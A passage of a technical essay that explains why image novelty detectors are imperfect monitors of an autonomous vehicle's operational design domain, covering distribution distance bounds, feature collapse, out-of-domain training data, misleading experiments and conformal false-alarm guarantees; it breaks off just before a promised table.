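The distance is half of 0 + 0.1 + 0.1, or 0.1. A monitor that raises an alarm on warehouses catches 10% of the outside images without any false alarms. To catch more, it has to raise alarms on terraced streets. If it raises an alarm on one in ninety of them, it reaches the permitted false alarm rate of 1% and catches another 1% of the outside images, which leaves 89% undetected.

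Nobody knows the distance between the image distributions inside and outside a real domain, because it depends on where and how often the vehicle leaves the domain. Developers can still find a lower bound if they have images from outside. If a monitor has a false-alarm rate of 0.2 and a miss rate of 0.3, the distance is at least 1 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.5, apart from sampling error. A poor monitor does not show that the distance is small, since a better one may exist.

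The distance also depends on which departures the developers include. Suppose half of their outside images come from night drives, which differ completely from the inside images, and the other half come from just beyond the boundary and have the same distribution as the inside images. The distance for the mixture is 0.5. A monitor that detects every night image and raises no false alarms then misses every image from just beyond the boundary, so its miss rate is 50%. The same monitor would have a miss rate of zero if it were tested only on night drives.

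A further difficulty is that developers fit a novelty detector without examples of what it should catch. Researchers have studied when such a detector can be learned, assuming that novel inputs come from a second distribution that appears only at test time. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) proves that no learning method can approach the error of the best available detector for every possible pair of distributions, partly because the two can overlap. Even the best detector's error may be large. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) proves more positive results, including some for novel inputs that lie at least a fixed distance from all familiar ones, a condition that images from the two ends of one terrace do not meet.

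### More frames and other sensors

A monitor can also examine several frames before it decides. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024) states in an appendix that, for N independent frames, the distance between the two distributions of whole sequences is at most N times the distance for one frame. If the single-frame distance is 0.001, the distance for a hundred independent frames is at most 0.1. If the single-frame distance is zero, the distance stays zero however many independent frames the taxi collects.

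In the warehouse example, the chance that none of ten independent frames shows a warehouse is 0.9 to the power of 10, or about 35%, so using ten such frames would cut the miss rate from 90% to 35% with no false alarms. But consecutive video frames are far from independent. If all ten come from the same few metres of terrace, the miss rate remains 90%. The monitor needs frames from different streets, and by the time it has them, the taxi may have been outside its district for several minutes.

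Dependence between frames can also be useful. A single sharp image shows almost nothing about the taxi's speed, but two images taken a tenth of a second apart show it, because the taxi moves one metre between them at 10 metres a second and two metres at 20. The individual frames could therefore have the same distribution at both speeds while the distributions of pairs differ clearly. This does not contradict the bound for N frames, which applies only to independent frames.

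A longer record does not solve the problem if it lacks the relevant information. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) defines an ideal monitor of observation sequences and measures monitors learned from data against it. According to the paper, even the ideal monitor can misjudge the risk because its observations do not fully match the state of the system. The paper therefore calls for practical monitors to be "cautious", meaning that they never estimate a lower risk than the ideal one. This caution reduces misses but increases false alarms.

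Adding a second sensor replaces the input x with a pair (x, y). The distance for the pair cannot be smaller than for x alone, because a monitor can ignore y. It is larger only if y adds information about the broken condition. A satellite receiver can tell the two ends of the terrace apart, except within a few metres of the boundary, where its position error matters. A second forward-facing camera would not help, because it films the same houses. *Sensor Synthesis for POMDPs with Reachability Objectives* (2017), which is about choosing sensors for a planning problem, allows for pairs of states that no available sensor can tell apart. Some vehicles also lack the right sensor. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) gives the example of a vehicle with no detector for smoke in the air.

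### Conditions that leave no trace in the image

A situation outside the domain can look familiar for several reasons, which call for different remedies. In the simplest case, the image contains no evidence that a condition of the domain has been broken. Domains contain many such conditions because they are defined in terms of the world, and sensor readings are only a proxy for it, as Abrecht and colleagues put it. The district boundary, for example, is a line on a regulator's map. Unless it is painted on the road, the only visual evidence of crossing it is whatever happens to differ between the neighbourhoods.

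A limit on operating hours can be just as invisible. Suppose the regulator also required the taxi to stop at 18:00. In June, the street at 18:05 looks much as it did at 17:55, and the light may be better than at noon on a cloudy day. Traffic may change a little over the ten minutes, so the distance between the distributions might not be zero, but such a small difference would be hard for a monitor to use, whereas the taxi can easily check the time with a clock.

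Speed is nearly invisible in a single frame when the exposure is short. The German Aerospace Center's drone from the first section could fly at up to 15 metres a second, but the limit for its person-detecting network was 10. Suppose its camera exposes each image for one thousandth of a second, and each pixel covers two centimetres of ground. During the exposure, the drone moves 8 millimetres at 8 metres a second and 12 millimetres at 12. Both distances are less than one pixel, so motion blur gives almost no sign that the drone has exceeded the network's limit. With an exposure ten times as long, the drone would move four pixels at the lower speed and six at the higher, and a monitor might detect the difference.

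In all these cases, the perception model may still work well. The missed departure still matters because the regulator may have drawn the boundary for a reason unrelated to the camera, such as a school or a level crossing a few streets further on.

### The same sign under another rule

An image can also look the same but mean something different. Suppose two neighbouring countries use the same round speed-limit sign, but one sets limits in miles per hour and the other in kilometres per hour. A taxi approved only for the first country crosses the border and meets a sign that reads "50". The sign resembles thousands in the training data, and the model reads the number correctly. But the controller takes the limit to be 50 miles per hour, or about 80 kilometres per hour, on a street where it is 50 kilometres per hour.

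Nothing in the image should trigger a novelty detector here. The model reads the printed number correctly, so testing it on more photographs of signs would not reveal the error. The output is wrong only if the model's task is to report the legal limit, which depends on the country as well as the image. A model given only the image cannot report that limit correctly in both countries.

The theorem from *Global Coherence* does help if the taxi cannot determine which country it is in. Driving at no more than 50 kilometres per hour obeys the sign under both rules, although it may hold up traffic where the limit is 80. The taxi would still be outside its approved domain, and the monitor would still not detect that.

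Hodge and colleagues describe a contrasting case, in which a vehicle developed for the European market encounters a Chinese traffic sign. The sign is outside the domain, and a novelty detector can flag it if the characters or layout are unlike anything in the training data. The flag would then match the domain boundary only because the developers left Chinese signs out of both the specification and the data.

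### Features that discard the difference

In other cases the image shows the broken condition, but the network has removed the evidence from the features that the detector uses. Suppose the taxi's developers trained its lane-marking network to give the same answer in bright and dim light. After sunset the taxi is outside its domain, which requires daylight. The street lamps light the markings clearly, so the features may be almost the same as at noon. A Mahalanobis distance calculated from those features would then be low, even though a simple average of the pixel values would be much lower than at noon.

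Feature extraction cannot increase the total variation distance, because a monitor that receives the whole image can compute the features and apply any alarm rule based on them. However, a rule based on the whole image may be impossible to apply using the features alone. The distance could be 0.95 for the images but only 0.1 for the features, and the bound with 0.1 would then apply to every detector that uses those features.

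Researchers call the extreme form feature collapse. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes it as different inputs mapping to identical features, and relates it to a known effect of training classifiers, in which the features of each class converge towards a single point. Training a network only to distinguish "lane" from "no lane" does not reward it for representing artificially lit and sunlit lanes differently. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) makes the same point about new inputs, noting that a model that has not learned to represent a new property separately may have no incentive to do so.

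A common remedy is to limit how much the network may compress or stretch distances between inputs. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) discusses this two-sided condition, called a bi-Lipschitz constraint:

K_L · d_I(x₁, x₂) ≤ d_F(e(x₁), e(x₂)) ≤ K_U · d_I(x₁, x₂)

Here d_I is a distance between inputs, d_F is a distance between their features, and K_L and K_U are positive constants. The left-hand side prevents collapse by requiring the distance between two inputs' features to be at least a fixed proportion of the distance between the inputs. The right-hand side stops small changes in the input from producing very large changes in the features.

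*Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) compared the bi-Lipschitz constraint with a different remedy, which rewards the network for features from which it can reconstruct the image. Even with this reward, some features that did not help with the task collapsed completely. The bi-Lipschitz constraint did reduce collapse, mostly because of its residual connections, which carry a layer's input around the layer unchanged. Keeping more information also hurt performance in one experiment, where a network trained on plain handwritten digits did worse on coloured digits when the researchers made it encode colour. They suggest that features irrelevant to the task can introduce spurious correlations.

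The constraint also depends on the measure of distance between inputs. Suppose the approval excluded streets with roadworks, and the only visible evidence of roadworks was a small plate under a sign. The plate covers 200 pixels in a greyscale image of two million, with brightness running from 0 to 1. Changing all 200 pixels from black to white moves the image by √200, or about 14, in Euclidean distance. Brightening the whole image by 0.05 moves it by about 71. The constraint therefore guarantees about five times as much movement in the features for a slight change of light as for the appearance of the plate. If the two images are identical, the distance between them, d_I, is zero, and the constraint doesn't guarantee any movement in the features.

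The output can still be correct when a feature has collapsed. The lane network may locate the markings as accurately under the lamps as in daylight. But another part of the taxi's perception may fail to detect a pedestrian in black clothes who steps out between two lamps. The lane network's low novelty scores would give no warning of this.

### Training data from beyond the domain

A detector can also accept a departure from the domain because its developers included similar departures in the reference data. It then treats such departures as normal, even if images from inside and outside the domain are easy to tell apart and its features preserve the difference.

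Such data can be common, as in the runway dataset LARD, where only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images, about 64%, lay inside the landing cone that Dario and colleagues used. They could check this because the images were rendered in Google Earth Studio from satellite and aerial imagery, and the simulated aircraft's position and attitude were recorded for each one. They split the images inside the cone by runway, using 6,410 images of 22 runways for training and 1,458 images of five others for validation.

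If they had fitted a novelty detector to all 12,212 images, it would have learned the 4,344 out-of-cone views as part of normal data. A simple count shows how many it would have to accept. Suppose its threshold rejects 5% of the images, or about 611. Even if all 611 came from outside the cone, the detector would accept the other 3,733, which is 86% of the out-of-cone images. In general, if a share β of the reference data lies outside the domain and the detector rejects a share α of all the reference data, its miss rate on the outside part is at least

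1 − α/β

whenever α is smaller than β. A stricter false-alarm target makes this worse. If the detector rejects only 1% of the images, its miss rate on the out-of-cone ones is at least 97%. The calculation does not depend on the type of score, so a better network or a better distance measure would not help. It applies to departures like those in the dataset, and says nothing about an aircraft that approaches in a way LARD does not include.

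Developers can avoid this problem by filtering the data, as Dario and colleagues did before training the network and the monitors they tested. Alternatively, developers could keep the out-of-domain images for training the perception model, since these may improve its accuracy near the edge of the domain, and fit the detector only to images from inside the domain. The detector would then raise alarms on some views that the model handles well.

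Filtering still does not make every removed image novel. The cone ends 3 nautical miles from the runway. At 3.05 miles, about 93 metres further out, the runway appears less than 2% smaller than it does at the limit. Similarly, one mile from the runway, an aircraft on a path angle of 2.0 degrees is about 6 metres lower than one on the minimum angle of 2.2 degrees. Images taken just outside the cone therefore closely resemble permitted images that remain in the training set. To separate the two, a novelty detector would need a threshold that exactly follows the cone's limits, and nothing in its training specifies those limits. The recorded position and angles show whether an image was taken inside the cone.

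### Poor visibility on the road

*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), by the US road safety regulator NHTSA, concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver assistance system that relies only on cameras. Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021 and introduced software to detect when the cameras' performance had degraded. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its visibility, such as glare and airborne obscurants, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash, or both. NHTSA found further crashes in Tesla's responses, and in each of them FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

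The regulator presents these findings as concerns, and they do not establish why the degradation software failed. It may have used features that discarded the effect of the glare, or its threshold may have been too high. The document also does not discuss an operational design domain for FSD, so the crashes are better read as examples of a missed operating condition than as proven departures from a written domain. In March 2026 the regulator upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, and NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) shows that it was still asking Tesla for information in July. Tesla had meanwhile developed an update to the degradation software, which by Tesla's own analysis might have affected three of the nine crashes the regulator had identified.

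## Why are novelty detectors taken for domain monitors?

Researchers often describe novelty detectors as monitors of the operational design domain, even though these detectors raise alarms inside the domain and miss departures from it. The description has some basis, because under certain assumptions a novelty detector and a domain monitor would agree on every input.

### When the two coincide

Let F be the set of inputs that count as familiar, s(D) the set of images that can arise inside the domain, and s(W∖D) the set that can arise outside it. A perfect novelty detector raises an alarm exactly when the input is not in F. It is also a perfect domain monitor if three premises hold:

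- Coverage: every image that can arise inside the domain is familiar, or s(D) ⊆ F.
- Purity: every familiar image can arise inside the domain, or F ⊆ s(D).
- Visibility: no image can arise both inside and outside the domain, or s(D) ∩ s(W∖D) = ∅.

If the situation is inside the domain, its image is in F by coverage, so the detector raises no alarm. If the situation is outside the domain, its image cannot also arise inside it, by visibility. The image is therefore not in F, by purity, so the detector raises an alarm.

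In some systems, a good novelty detector would also be a good domain monitor, or close to one. An example would be a camera in a sealed box above a conveyor belt, with one lamp and twelve known types of part. The stated conditions are that the lamp works and that the part is one of the twelve. A few thousand images could show nearly everything that happens under these conditions, and a dead lamp or a foreign part would change the image.

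All three premises fail for the taxi, but developers can fix some better than others. Coverage improves with more recordings but never becomes complete. Purity fails if the recordings include night drives or streets beyond the boundary, but developers can filter those images out. Visibility fails for the district boundary, and fixing that requires another sensor. A monitor that reads the taxi's position can then check the boundary directly, without a novelty score.

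Guidance on training data encourages developers to aim for part of this ideal. Hodge and colleagues want the data to be complete, relevant, accurate and balanced. Complete data cover the intended domain, and relevant data contain nothing out-of-distribution, so these two criteria roughly amount to coverage and purity. None of the four requires visibility, so a developer could satisfy them all even if some inputs look the same on both sides of the domain's boundary.

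### Conflicting uses of the terms

The vocabulary adds to the confusion. Hodge and colleagues use out-of-distribution detection to detect domain violations. They also define the boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution by the limits in the specification, such as levels of rain or a maximum wind speed. In this usage, the snowstorm at night is out-of-distribution because the taxi is approved only for daylight, regardless of what its training images show.

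But their diagram of the same concepts separates situations outside the domain from inputs that are inside it but beyond what the model has learned. They call the second group out-of-distribution with respect to the model. It includes rare signs with too few training images and signs that the model failed to learn because of its training settings. The term "out-of-distribution" therefore covers departures from the domain, novel inputs and some errors on familiar inputs.

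Hodge and colleagues object when other authors equate "out-of-distribution" with "unsafe". They note that a system can handle an unknown scenario safely, and that a monitor that is right 99% of the time can still leave serious hazards. They add that safety cannot be guaranteed in out-of-distribution scenarios, because the safety case assumes the intended domain. That reasoning does not apply to the parade float, which is novel but inside the domain.

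A more deliberate version of the identification comes from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, treat estimating the expected inputs from the training set as one way to define some aspect of the domain. They distinguish the complete domain that people have in mind from the incomplete specification that people write. Every situation in the intended domain satisfies the written conditions, but so do some situations that nobody intended. The training set can help narrow the specification.

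The snowstorm at noon shows why this idea is appealing. The taxi's approval permits it only because nobody thought of snow. If the developers also recorded no snow, a novelty detector may raise an alarm and so supply the missing condition. But the parade float produces the same evidence, and the engineers would have permitted it had anyone asked. Something may be missing from the data because someone meant to exclude it, or only because the recording cars never encountered it.

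Cheng and colleagues also describe a monitor that uses this substitution in a mathematical proof. For each neuron in one layer of the network, developers record the smallest and largest values on the dataset and add a small margin. A verification program then tries to prove that no combination of values within these ranges leads to an unsafe output. At runtime, the monitor raises an alarm if any neuron leaves its range. The ranges replace the domain, which nobody could write as a formula over pixels. The proof therefore assumes that the neuron values are familiar, which is different from assuming that the taxi is inside the district in daylight.

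Even two 2026 papers that both address vision-based landing disagree about how to classify monitors. Dario and colleagues restrict out-of-distribution monitoring to the image and any data recorded with it. They argue that an alarm based on the model's internal features could come from an unusual image or from the model's misreading of an ordinary one. They therefore reclassify most detectors in the literature, including Mahalanobis distance and the energy score, as monitors of the model scope. They also reserve the term "OOD threat" for inputs inside the domain, so the snowstorm at night would count only as a domain violation.

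Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, place out-of-distribution detection at the output, where it might compare the answers of several models. They leave the input to domain monitoring, whose task they describe as deciding whether the input plausibly belongs to the operational environment. That is close to what an image novelty detector tries to decide. Dario and colleagues use "out-of-model-scope" to mean that the model's answer is wrong, while Valentin and colleagues use it to mean that the model's internal representation lacks the features its answer should rest on.

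An engineer asked to install an "out-of-distribution monitor" could therefore build a check on image brightness under one scheme or a comparison of model outputs under the other, and neither would check the aircraft's position.

### Experiments with only one boundary

Many experiments also fail to show the difference between a novel input and a departure from the operational design domain, because they have only one boundary. In *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Cai and Koutsoukos (2020) tested two novelty detectors on an emergency braking system in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. A network estimates the distance to a stopped car from camera images, and a controller uses the estimate to brake. The simulator has a rain setting from 0 to 100, which in this experiment affects only the camera images. Training used values from 0 to 20.

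They then ran 200 braking episodes with increasing rain and counted the 92 in which the rain setting exceeded 20 as out-of-distribution. Six of the twelve detector configurations made no errors, and the other six raised one or two false alarms in the remaining 108 episodes. On average, the alarms came 12 to 21 frames after the setting passed 20, or within about a second.

These are good results for detecting rain beyond the training range. Because the study does not set a separate limit on the rain in which the car may drive, readers may take them as results for a domain monitor with a limit of 20, though a regulator might choose another limit. In each episode, the rain started between 0 and 10 and rose by 0.1 to 0.5 per time step for 60 to 100 steps, so it ended between 6 and 60. The following table shows how an error-free configuration scores against three possible limits, using the same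 episodes and alarms.

| Permitted rain | Episodes that leave the domain | False alarms | Missed departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20, as in training | 92 | 0 of 108 | 0 of 92 |
| 0 to 60 | 0 | 92 of 200 | None possible |
| 0 to 5 | 200 | None possible | 108 of 200 |

The perfect score in the top row becomes a false-alarm rate of 46% under the wider limit and a miss rate of 54% under the narrower one. Under the narrower limit, the 92 alarms also come late, because the detector does not fire until the rain passes 20. The error rates therefore depend on an unstated choice to treat the training range as the permitted range.

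One of the episodes with permitted rain still contained a small in-domain novelty, a speed-limit sign that one detector could not reconstruct accurately. The detector's novelty score rose until the car had passed the sign. Cai and Koutsoukos say that such novelties will always occur, even with more training data. They also list three things an unusual score can mean, none of which is a broken domain condition: a rare example from the training distribution, an example from another distribution, or training data that break the statistical assumptions of the test.

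A second experiment used black lines painted on the road to mislead a self-driving controller. The detectors, trained on images recorded at clear and cloudy noons without such lines, raised alarms in all 105 episodes, and the car crashed in 69. The other 36 alarms were correct detections of novelty, but an engineer who equated novelty with danger would have expected crashes in those episodes too. Painted lines would also not take the car outside an operational design domain limited only to noon.

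Ramakrishna, Rahiminasab and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE for Cyber-Physical Systems*, used CARLA to test a detector that also reports which feature of the scene caused an alarm. Their training range was 0 to 50 for both rain and brightness. The four out-of-distribution test scenes were:

| Test scene | Rain | Brightness | Road segment |
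|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain | 40, then 60 | 0 | 2 |
| High brightness | 0 | 25, then 60 | 2 |
| Both | 50, then 75 | 40, then 60 | 2 |
| New road | 0 | 0 | 7 |

The detector examines images, but its alarms are scored as correct or incorrect according to the simulator settings. A domain specification uses the same kind of settings, so the training range already looks like a specification. The range even serves as one for settings that no training image shows. In Ramakrishna and colleagues' description, the eight training scenes show only road segments 1 and 2. The test scene that counts as in-distribution uses segment 3, which is within the stated training range of segments 1 to 3.

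The new-road scene is the one most likely to be novel but still inside the domain. If the car had permission to drive anywhere in the simulated town in moderate weather, segment 7 would be inside the domain, and an alarm there would be correct for a novelty detector but false for a domain monitor. The study doesn't define where and in what weather the car may drive, so it counts the alarm as correct.

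A simulator makes it easy to set two boundaries instead of one. Suppose developers train on rain from 0 to 20 and from 40 to 60, while the specification permits 0 to 40. Four test values then cover all the combinations:

| Rain | Training data | Domain | Perfect novelty detector | Perfect domain monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Familiar | Inside | Accepts | Accepts |
| 30 | Novel | Inside | Alarm | Accepts |
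| 50 | Familiar | Outside | Accepts | Alarm |
| 70 | Novel | Outside | Alarm | Alarm |

Even work that carefully separates novelty detection from domain monitoring can mix the two. Dario and colleagues' written domain requires clear daylight without fog, and they reserve novelty monitoring for inputs inside the domain. Yet they test their novelty detector on five image corruptions, including synthetic fog. Foggy images are domain violations by their own definitions, but their domain monitor cannot detect them because it checks only the aircraft's recorded position and attitude.

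### Foreign datasets as the "outside"

Image benchmarks often merge the properties more completely by taking novel inputs from an unrelated dataset. Cheng and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and then gave them 10,000 pictures of clothing. The networks assigned about 4,000 of these to some digit with a probability of at least 0.95. This clearly shows overconfidence, but it cannot show which kind of monitor would help. A picture of a shirt is unlike the training data, is outside any sensible domain for a digit reader, and has no correct digit label. A monitor that detected any one of these properties could reject the clothing and get a high score.

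Cheng and colleagues criticise this design themselves, calling their use of only clothing as the "outside" for digits a counterexample to principled data collection. They ask for tests that fit the intended function and its domain. For a digit reader, those tests would also include unfamiliar but permitted digits, such as the photographed house numbers in the full-spectrum test, and familiar-looking digits from an excluded source.

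The same problem can arise without a second dataset. Valentin and colleagues made their negative examples by cropping landing images so that all four corners of the runway were outside the frame. Their monitor separated these from ordinary crops with an AUROC of 0.96, using only 34 of the 512 features extracted from the model. But a crop without a runway both breaks the condition in Dario and colleagues' domain that the runway be fully visible and leaves the model with no correct answer. Valentin and colleagues themselves say the result shows that the monitor can detect whether the image contains a runway.

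### A monitor without a list of conditions

Developers also use novelty detectors as domain monitors because they can fit them to training data they already have, whereas monitoring the domain directly requires a list of conditions and a way to measure each one. Cheng and colleagues note that a complete formal description of the domain is often unavailable or infeasible, and that some conditions may refer to events the system cannot observe. Dario and colleagues say that engineers mostly turn to machine learning because they cannot specify the operating conditions well. If so, it is often hardest to write a domain monitor for the systems that most need one.

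Novelty detectors also need no record of past failures. Rahman, Corke and Dayoub (2021), in *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception*, call a monitor "implicit" if it requires no examples of the model's successes and failures. They suggest that a robot that detects an out-of-distribution input can switch to a fail-safe mode or hand control to a person. One navigating robot in their survey used an autoencoder to recognise unfamiliar images and then fell back on a safer behaviour. They report that it had fewer collisions than the baseline and reached its goals faster.

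A novelty detector can be better than no domain monitor, even though it is an imperfect proxy for one. The robot's detector, for example, was useful without any statement of a domain. But the benefit depends on how often the vehicle leaves the domain and how much harm a false alarm does. Suppose that one image in a thousand comes from outside the domain, and that the detector catches half of these while rejecting 5% of the images from inside. Out of 100,000 images, it catches 50 of the 100 outside images and raises 4,995 false alarms. It is worth having only if catching one outside image justifies about a hundred false alarms. That may be true if an alarm makes the taxi slow down a little, but it is much less likely if the taxi stops in traffic. Developers also need images from outside the domain to know what fraction the detector catches.

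The defence is strongest for conditions that nobody has written down or that no instrument can measure, because the only alternative is to have no monitor. It fails for the taxi's district boundary, which a satellite receiver can check.

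## What can a novelty detector certify?

A developer who wants to use a novelty detector in a safety argument has to state what it guarantees. The developer might claim that it rarely raises false alarms, that it catches most of the inputs it is meant to, or that the model's output is correct whenever the detector accepts an input. A more technical claim is that every accepted input lies in a set over which a property of the model has been proved. These claims need different evidence, and for some of them nobody can supply it.

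### A limit on false alarms

A raw novelty score has no natural scale. A Mahalanobis distance of 40 doesn't tell an engineer how often ordinary images score that high. Conformal anomaly detection replaces the score with a rank. The developers set aside n images that they did not use to fit the detector, called the calibration set, and compute their scores. For a new image with score S, the conformal p-value is

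p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as S) / (n + 1)

The detector raises an alarm when p is at most a chosen level α. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) explains that the probability of a false alarm is then at most α, provided that the new image and the calibration images are exchangeable. Images are exchangeable if reordering them would not change their joint probability distribution, as is the case for independent draws from a single distribution.

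The proof uses only the ranks of the scores. If the n + 1 images are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n + 1 scores. An alarm requires a place among the top α(n + 1), and ties only make alarms rarer. With 999 calibration images and a level of 0.01, the new score must be among the ten highest of 1,000, which has a probability of 1%.

The argument holds whatever the images show and for any fixed score, including the energy score and reconstruction error. Cai and Koutsoukos built their rain detectors on it. It does require enough calibration images. With n of them, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a detector set to 0.01 can never raise an alarm if it has fewer than 99.

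A false-alarm rate of 1% is high for a camera. At 10 frames a second, the taxi's camera produces 600 images a minute, so the detector may give about six false alarms a minute, or 2,880 in an eight-hour shift. To expect only one per shift, the developers would have to set α to 1/288,000, which requires at least 287,999 calibration images. Lowering α also makes the detector miss more novel inputs.

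Hennhöfer and colleagues describe another target, the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls it for a batch of m images. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kα/m, and flags the images with the k smallest p-values. A moving taxi can't wait for a batch to fill, and online versions of the procedure are more conservative because they can't use later p-values.

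In both approaches, an alarm counts as false if the image came from the same distribution as the calibration images, whether or not it came from inside the domain. If 0.5% of the calibration images show an underpass, the detector could raise an alarm on every underpass image and still keep its overall false alarm rate at 1%. A taxi that moved to a route with many underpasses would have far more alarms without leaving its domain. The 1% rate applies to the domain only if the calibration images are a random sample of the taxi's operation there.

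### One calibration set for many images

The guarantee also holds only on average over the calibration sets that the developers might have drawn, and they have only one. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) point out in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that a method that works on average across researchers with different data may not satisfy an individual researcher.

The size of this effect is easy to calculate for independent images. With 999 calibration images and a level of 0.01, the alarm threshold is the tenth-highest calibration score. The actual false-alarm rate above that threshold follows a beta distribution with parameters 10 and 990. Its mean is 1%, but about 46% of calibration sets give a rate above 1%, and 90% give a rate between about 0.5% and 1.6%. For the taxi, that range is three to nine false alarms a minute.

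Developers can guard against an unlucky calibration set by using a higher threshold. If they choose the fifth-highest score, the actual false-alarm rate exceeds 1% for only about 3% of calibration sets. The average false-alarm rate falls to 0.5%, but the detector will generally miss more novel inputs. Bates and colleagues construct p-values that give this kind of protection at all levels at once, and also find that the stronger guarantee sometimes reduces detection power.

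Reusing one calibration set also causes a problem when a monitor pools evidence from many images. If the calibration scores happen to be low, every later image gets a p-value that is too small. The correlation between any two images' p-values is tiny, but its effect accumulates over thousands of images. Bates and colleagues examine Fisher's method, which multiplies the p-values and compares the product with what chance would produce. For large samples with three times as many new images as calibration images, a test with a nominal false-alarm probability of 5% has an actual probability of 20.5%. With 1,000 calibration images, the taxi would reach that ratio in five minutes. As the number of new images grows further, the probability approaches 50%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still controls the average false discovery rate when images share a calibration set.

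### Frames from the same drive

These results still assume independent images, but consecutive video frames are strongly correlated, and the consequences depend on where the correlation occurs. Suppose the developers pick one random frame from each of 999 drives, and the taxi's next drive comes from the same population of drives. A random frame from the new drive is exchangeable with the calibration frames, so the false-alarm rate over many drives is still at most 1%. But the alarms may come in bursts. In an extreme case, the taxi could complete 99 drives without an alarm and then have one on every frame of the hundredth, perhaps because of low sun. An operator who had planned for brief, scattered slowdowns would have a taxi that could not finish its trip.

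The guarantee fails even for a single frame if all 999 calibration images come from one drive. At 10 frames a second, they cover 100 seconds of driving. An ordinary image from another street may well score higher than nearly all of them.

*CODiT* (Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues, 2022) presents a detector for such sequences that scores windows of 16 consecutive frames. The detector applies one of five transformations to each window, such as shuffling the frames, reversing them or leaving them unchanged. A network then predicts which transformation was applied, and the prediction error is the novelty score. This score can reveal a camera stuck on one ordinary frame, which a detector that examines frames separately would probably miss because each frame looks normal.

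Kaur and colleagues draw one calibration window from each recorded drive to keep the windows independent, so the calibration set is very small. Their main simulated experiment had 13 calibration drives, so no single p-value could be lower than 1/14, or about 7%. They therefore repeat the calculation 20 times with newly drawn windows and transformations, and combine the 20 p-values by Fisher's method.

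The theorem limits the false-alarm probability for one window to the chosen level. Its proof treats the 20 combined p-values as independent, which is doubtful because they all describe the same window, and an unusual window would tend to lower them all. In a separate test that combined five p-values, the average false-alarm rate did match the target.

Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee for a whole sequence would require a new, independent calibration set for every input. At 10 frames a second and 999 images per set, an hour of driving would use about 36 million calibration images. They reuse fixed sets instead and accept that the average rate over a sequence may be higher than the target.

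Correlation may do only modest damage in some cases. Barber and Pananjady (2025) study a related conformal method in *Predictive inference for time series*, which predicts a range for the next value in a series. They bound the loss in reliability by a "switch coefficient", which measures how far dependence over time breaks exchangeability. To use such a bound, the taxi's developers would need to know how long the dependence lasts. Resemblance between frames a second apart may do little harm, but resemblance that lasts through an afternoon of low sun could do more.

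### A guarantee for the whole shift

A stricter approach limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm. *WATCH* (2025) describes the standard tool, a conformal test martingale, as a form of betting. The monitor starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets on each new p-value. If the data are exchangeable, the p-values are evenly spread and the bets are fair. The bets pay off if the p-values depart from that even spread. Under exchangeability, the probability that the money ever reaches c units is at most 1/c, by Ville's inequality. A monitor that raises an alarm at 20 units therefore has at most a 5% chance of any false alarm, however long the taxi drives.

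That would be a great improvement on 2,880 false alarms per shift, but it requires the entire stream to be exchangeable. Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, checked this requirement on five real forecasting streams, where the monitor decided when to update a model that corrected the forecasts. They set the false-alarm limit at 5%, but all 135 runs on clean streams raised an alarm. They attribute this to the stream of scores, not to how they built the monitor. Forecasting data differ from camera images, so the result does not give a false-alarm rate for the taxi. But a camera's scores also depend on one another, and the developers would have to measure how badly that breaks the guarantee.

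More recent work has not removed the difficulty. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) finds that other sequential detectors have the same fault when given the same invalid p-values. A remedy has to restore exchangeability or use evidence that stays valid for dependent data. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) reuses one frozen reference set over a stream and states that it has not proved the condition Ville's inequality requires in that case. It therefore calls its false-alarm limits nominal and checks them only over the periods tested.

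The threshold can also adapt. *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (2026) weights calibration scores differently to try to keep a desired alarm rate when the data are not exchangeable. In safety monitoring, however, a detector that holds its alarm rate steady by recalibrating on recent scores will also raise its threshold during a slow change that should cause an alarm, such as dusk.

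### Why no detection rate follows

Even a flawless guarantee on false alarms does not ensure that a detector will find anomalies. A monitor that ignores the camera and raises an alarm at random on 1% of frames has a false-alarm rate of exactly 1%, so it meets the same guarantee as the conformal detector. But it flags only 1% of frames from snowstorms, night drives or anything else. Hennhöfer and colleagues note that the quality of the score affects how much a detector finds, and that the proof of validity does not depend on it. In their demonstration on a public dataset of space shuttle readings, the method found 99% of the anomalies. That result is specific to the dataset and does not follow from the theory.

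Kaur and colleagues showed how wide the gap can be in an experiment comparing CODiT with earlier detectors, including those by Cai and Koutsoukos and by Ramakrishna and colleagues. They credited these three with a false-alarm guarantee. They recorded simulated drives in clear daytime weather and used software to add gradually increasing fog, snow or darkness. The table gives the share of altered windows that each detector caught when its threshold accepted 90% of the clear-weather windows.

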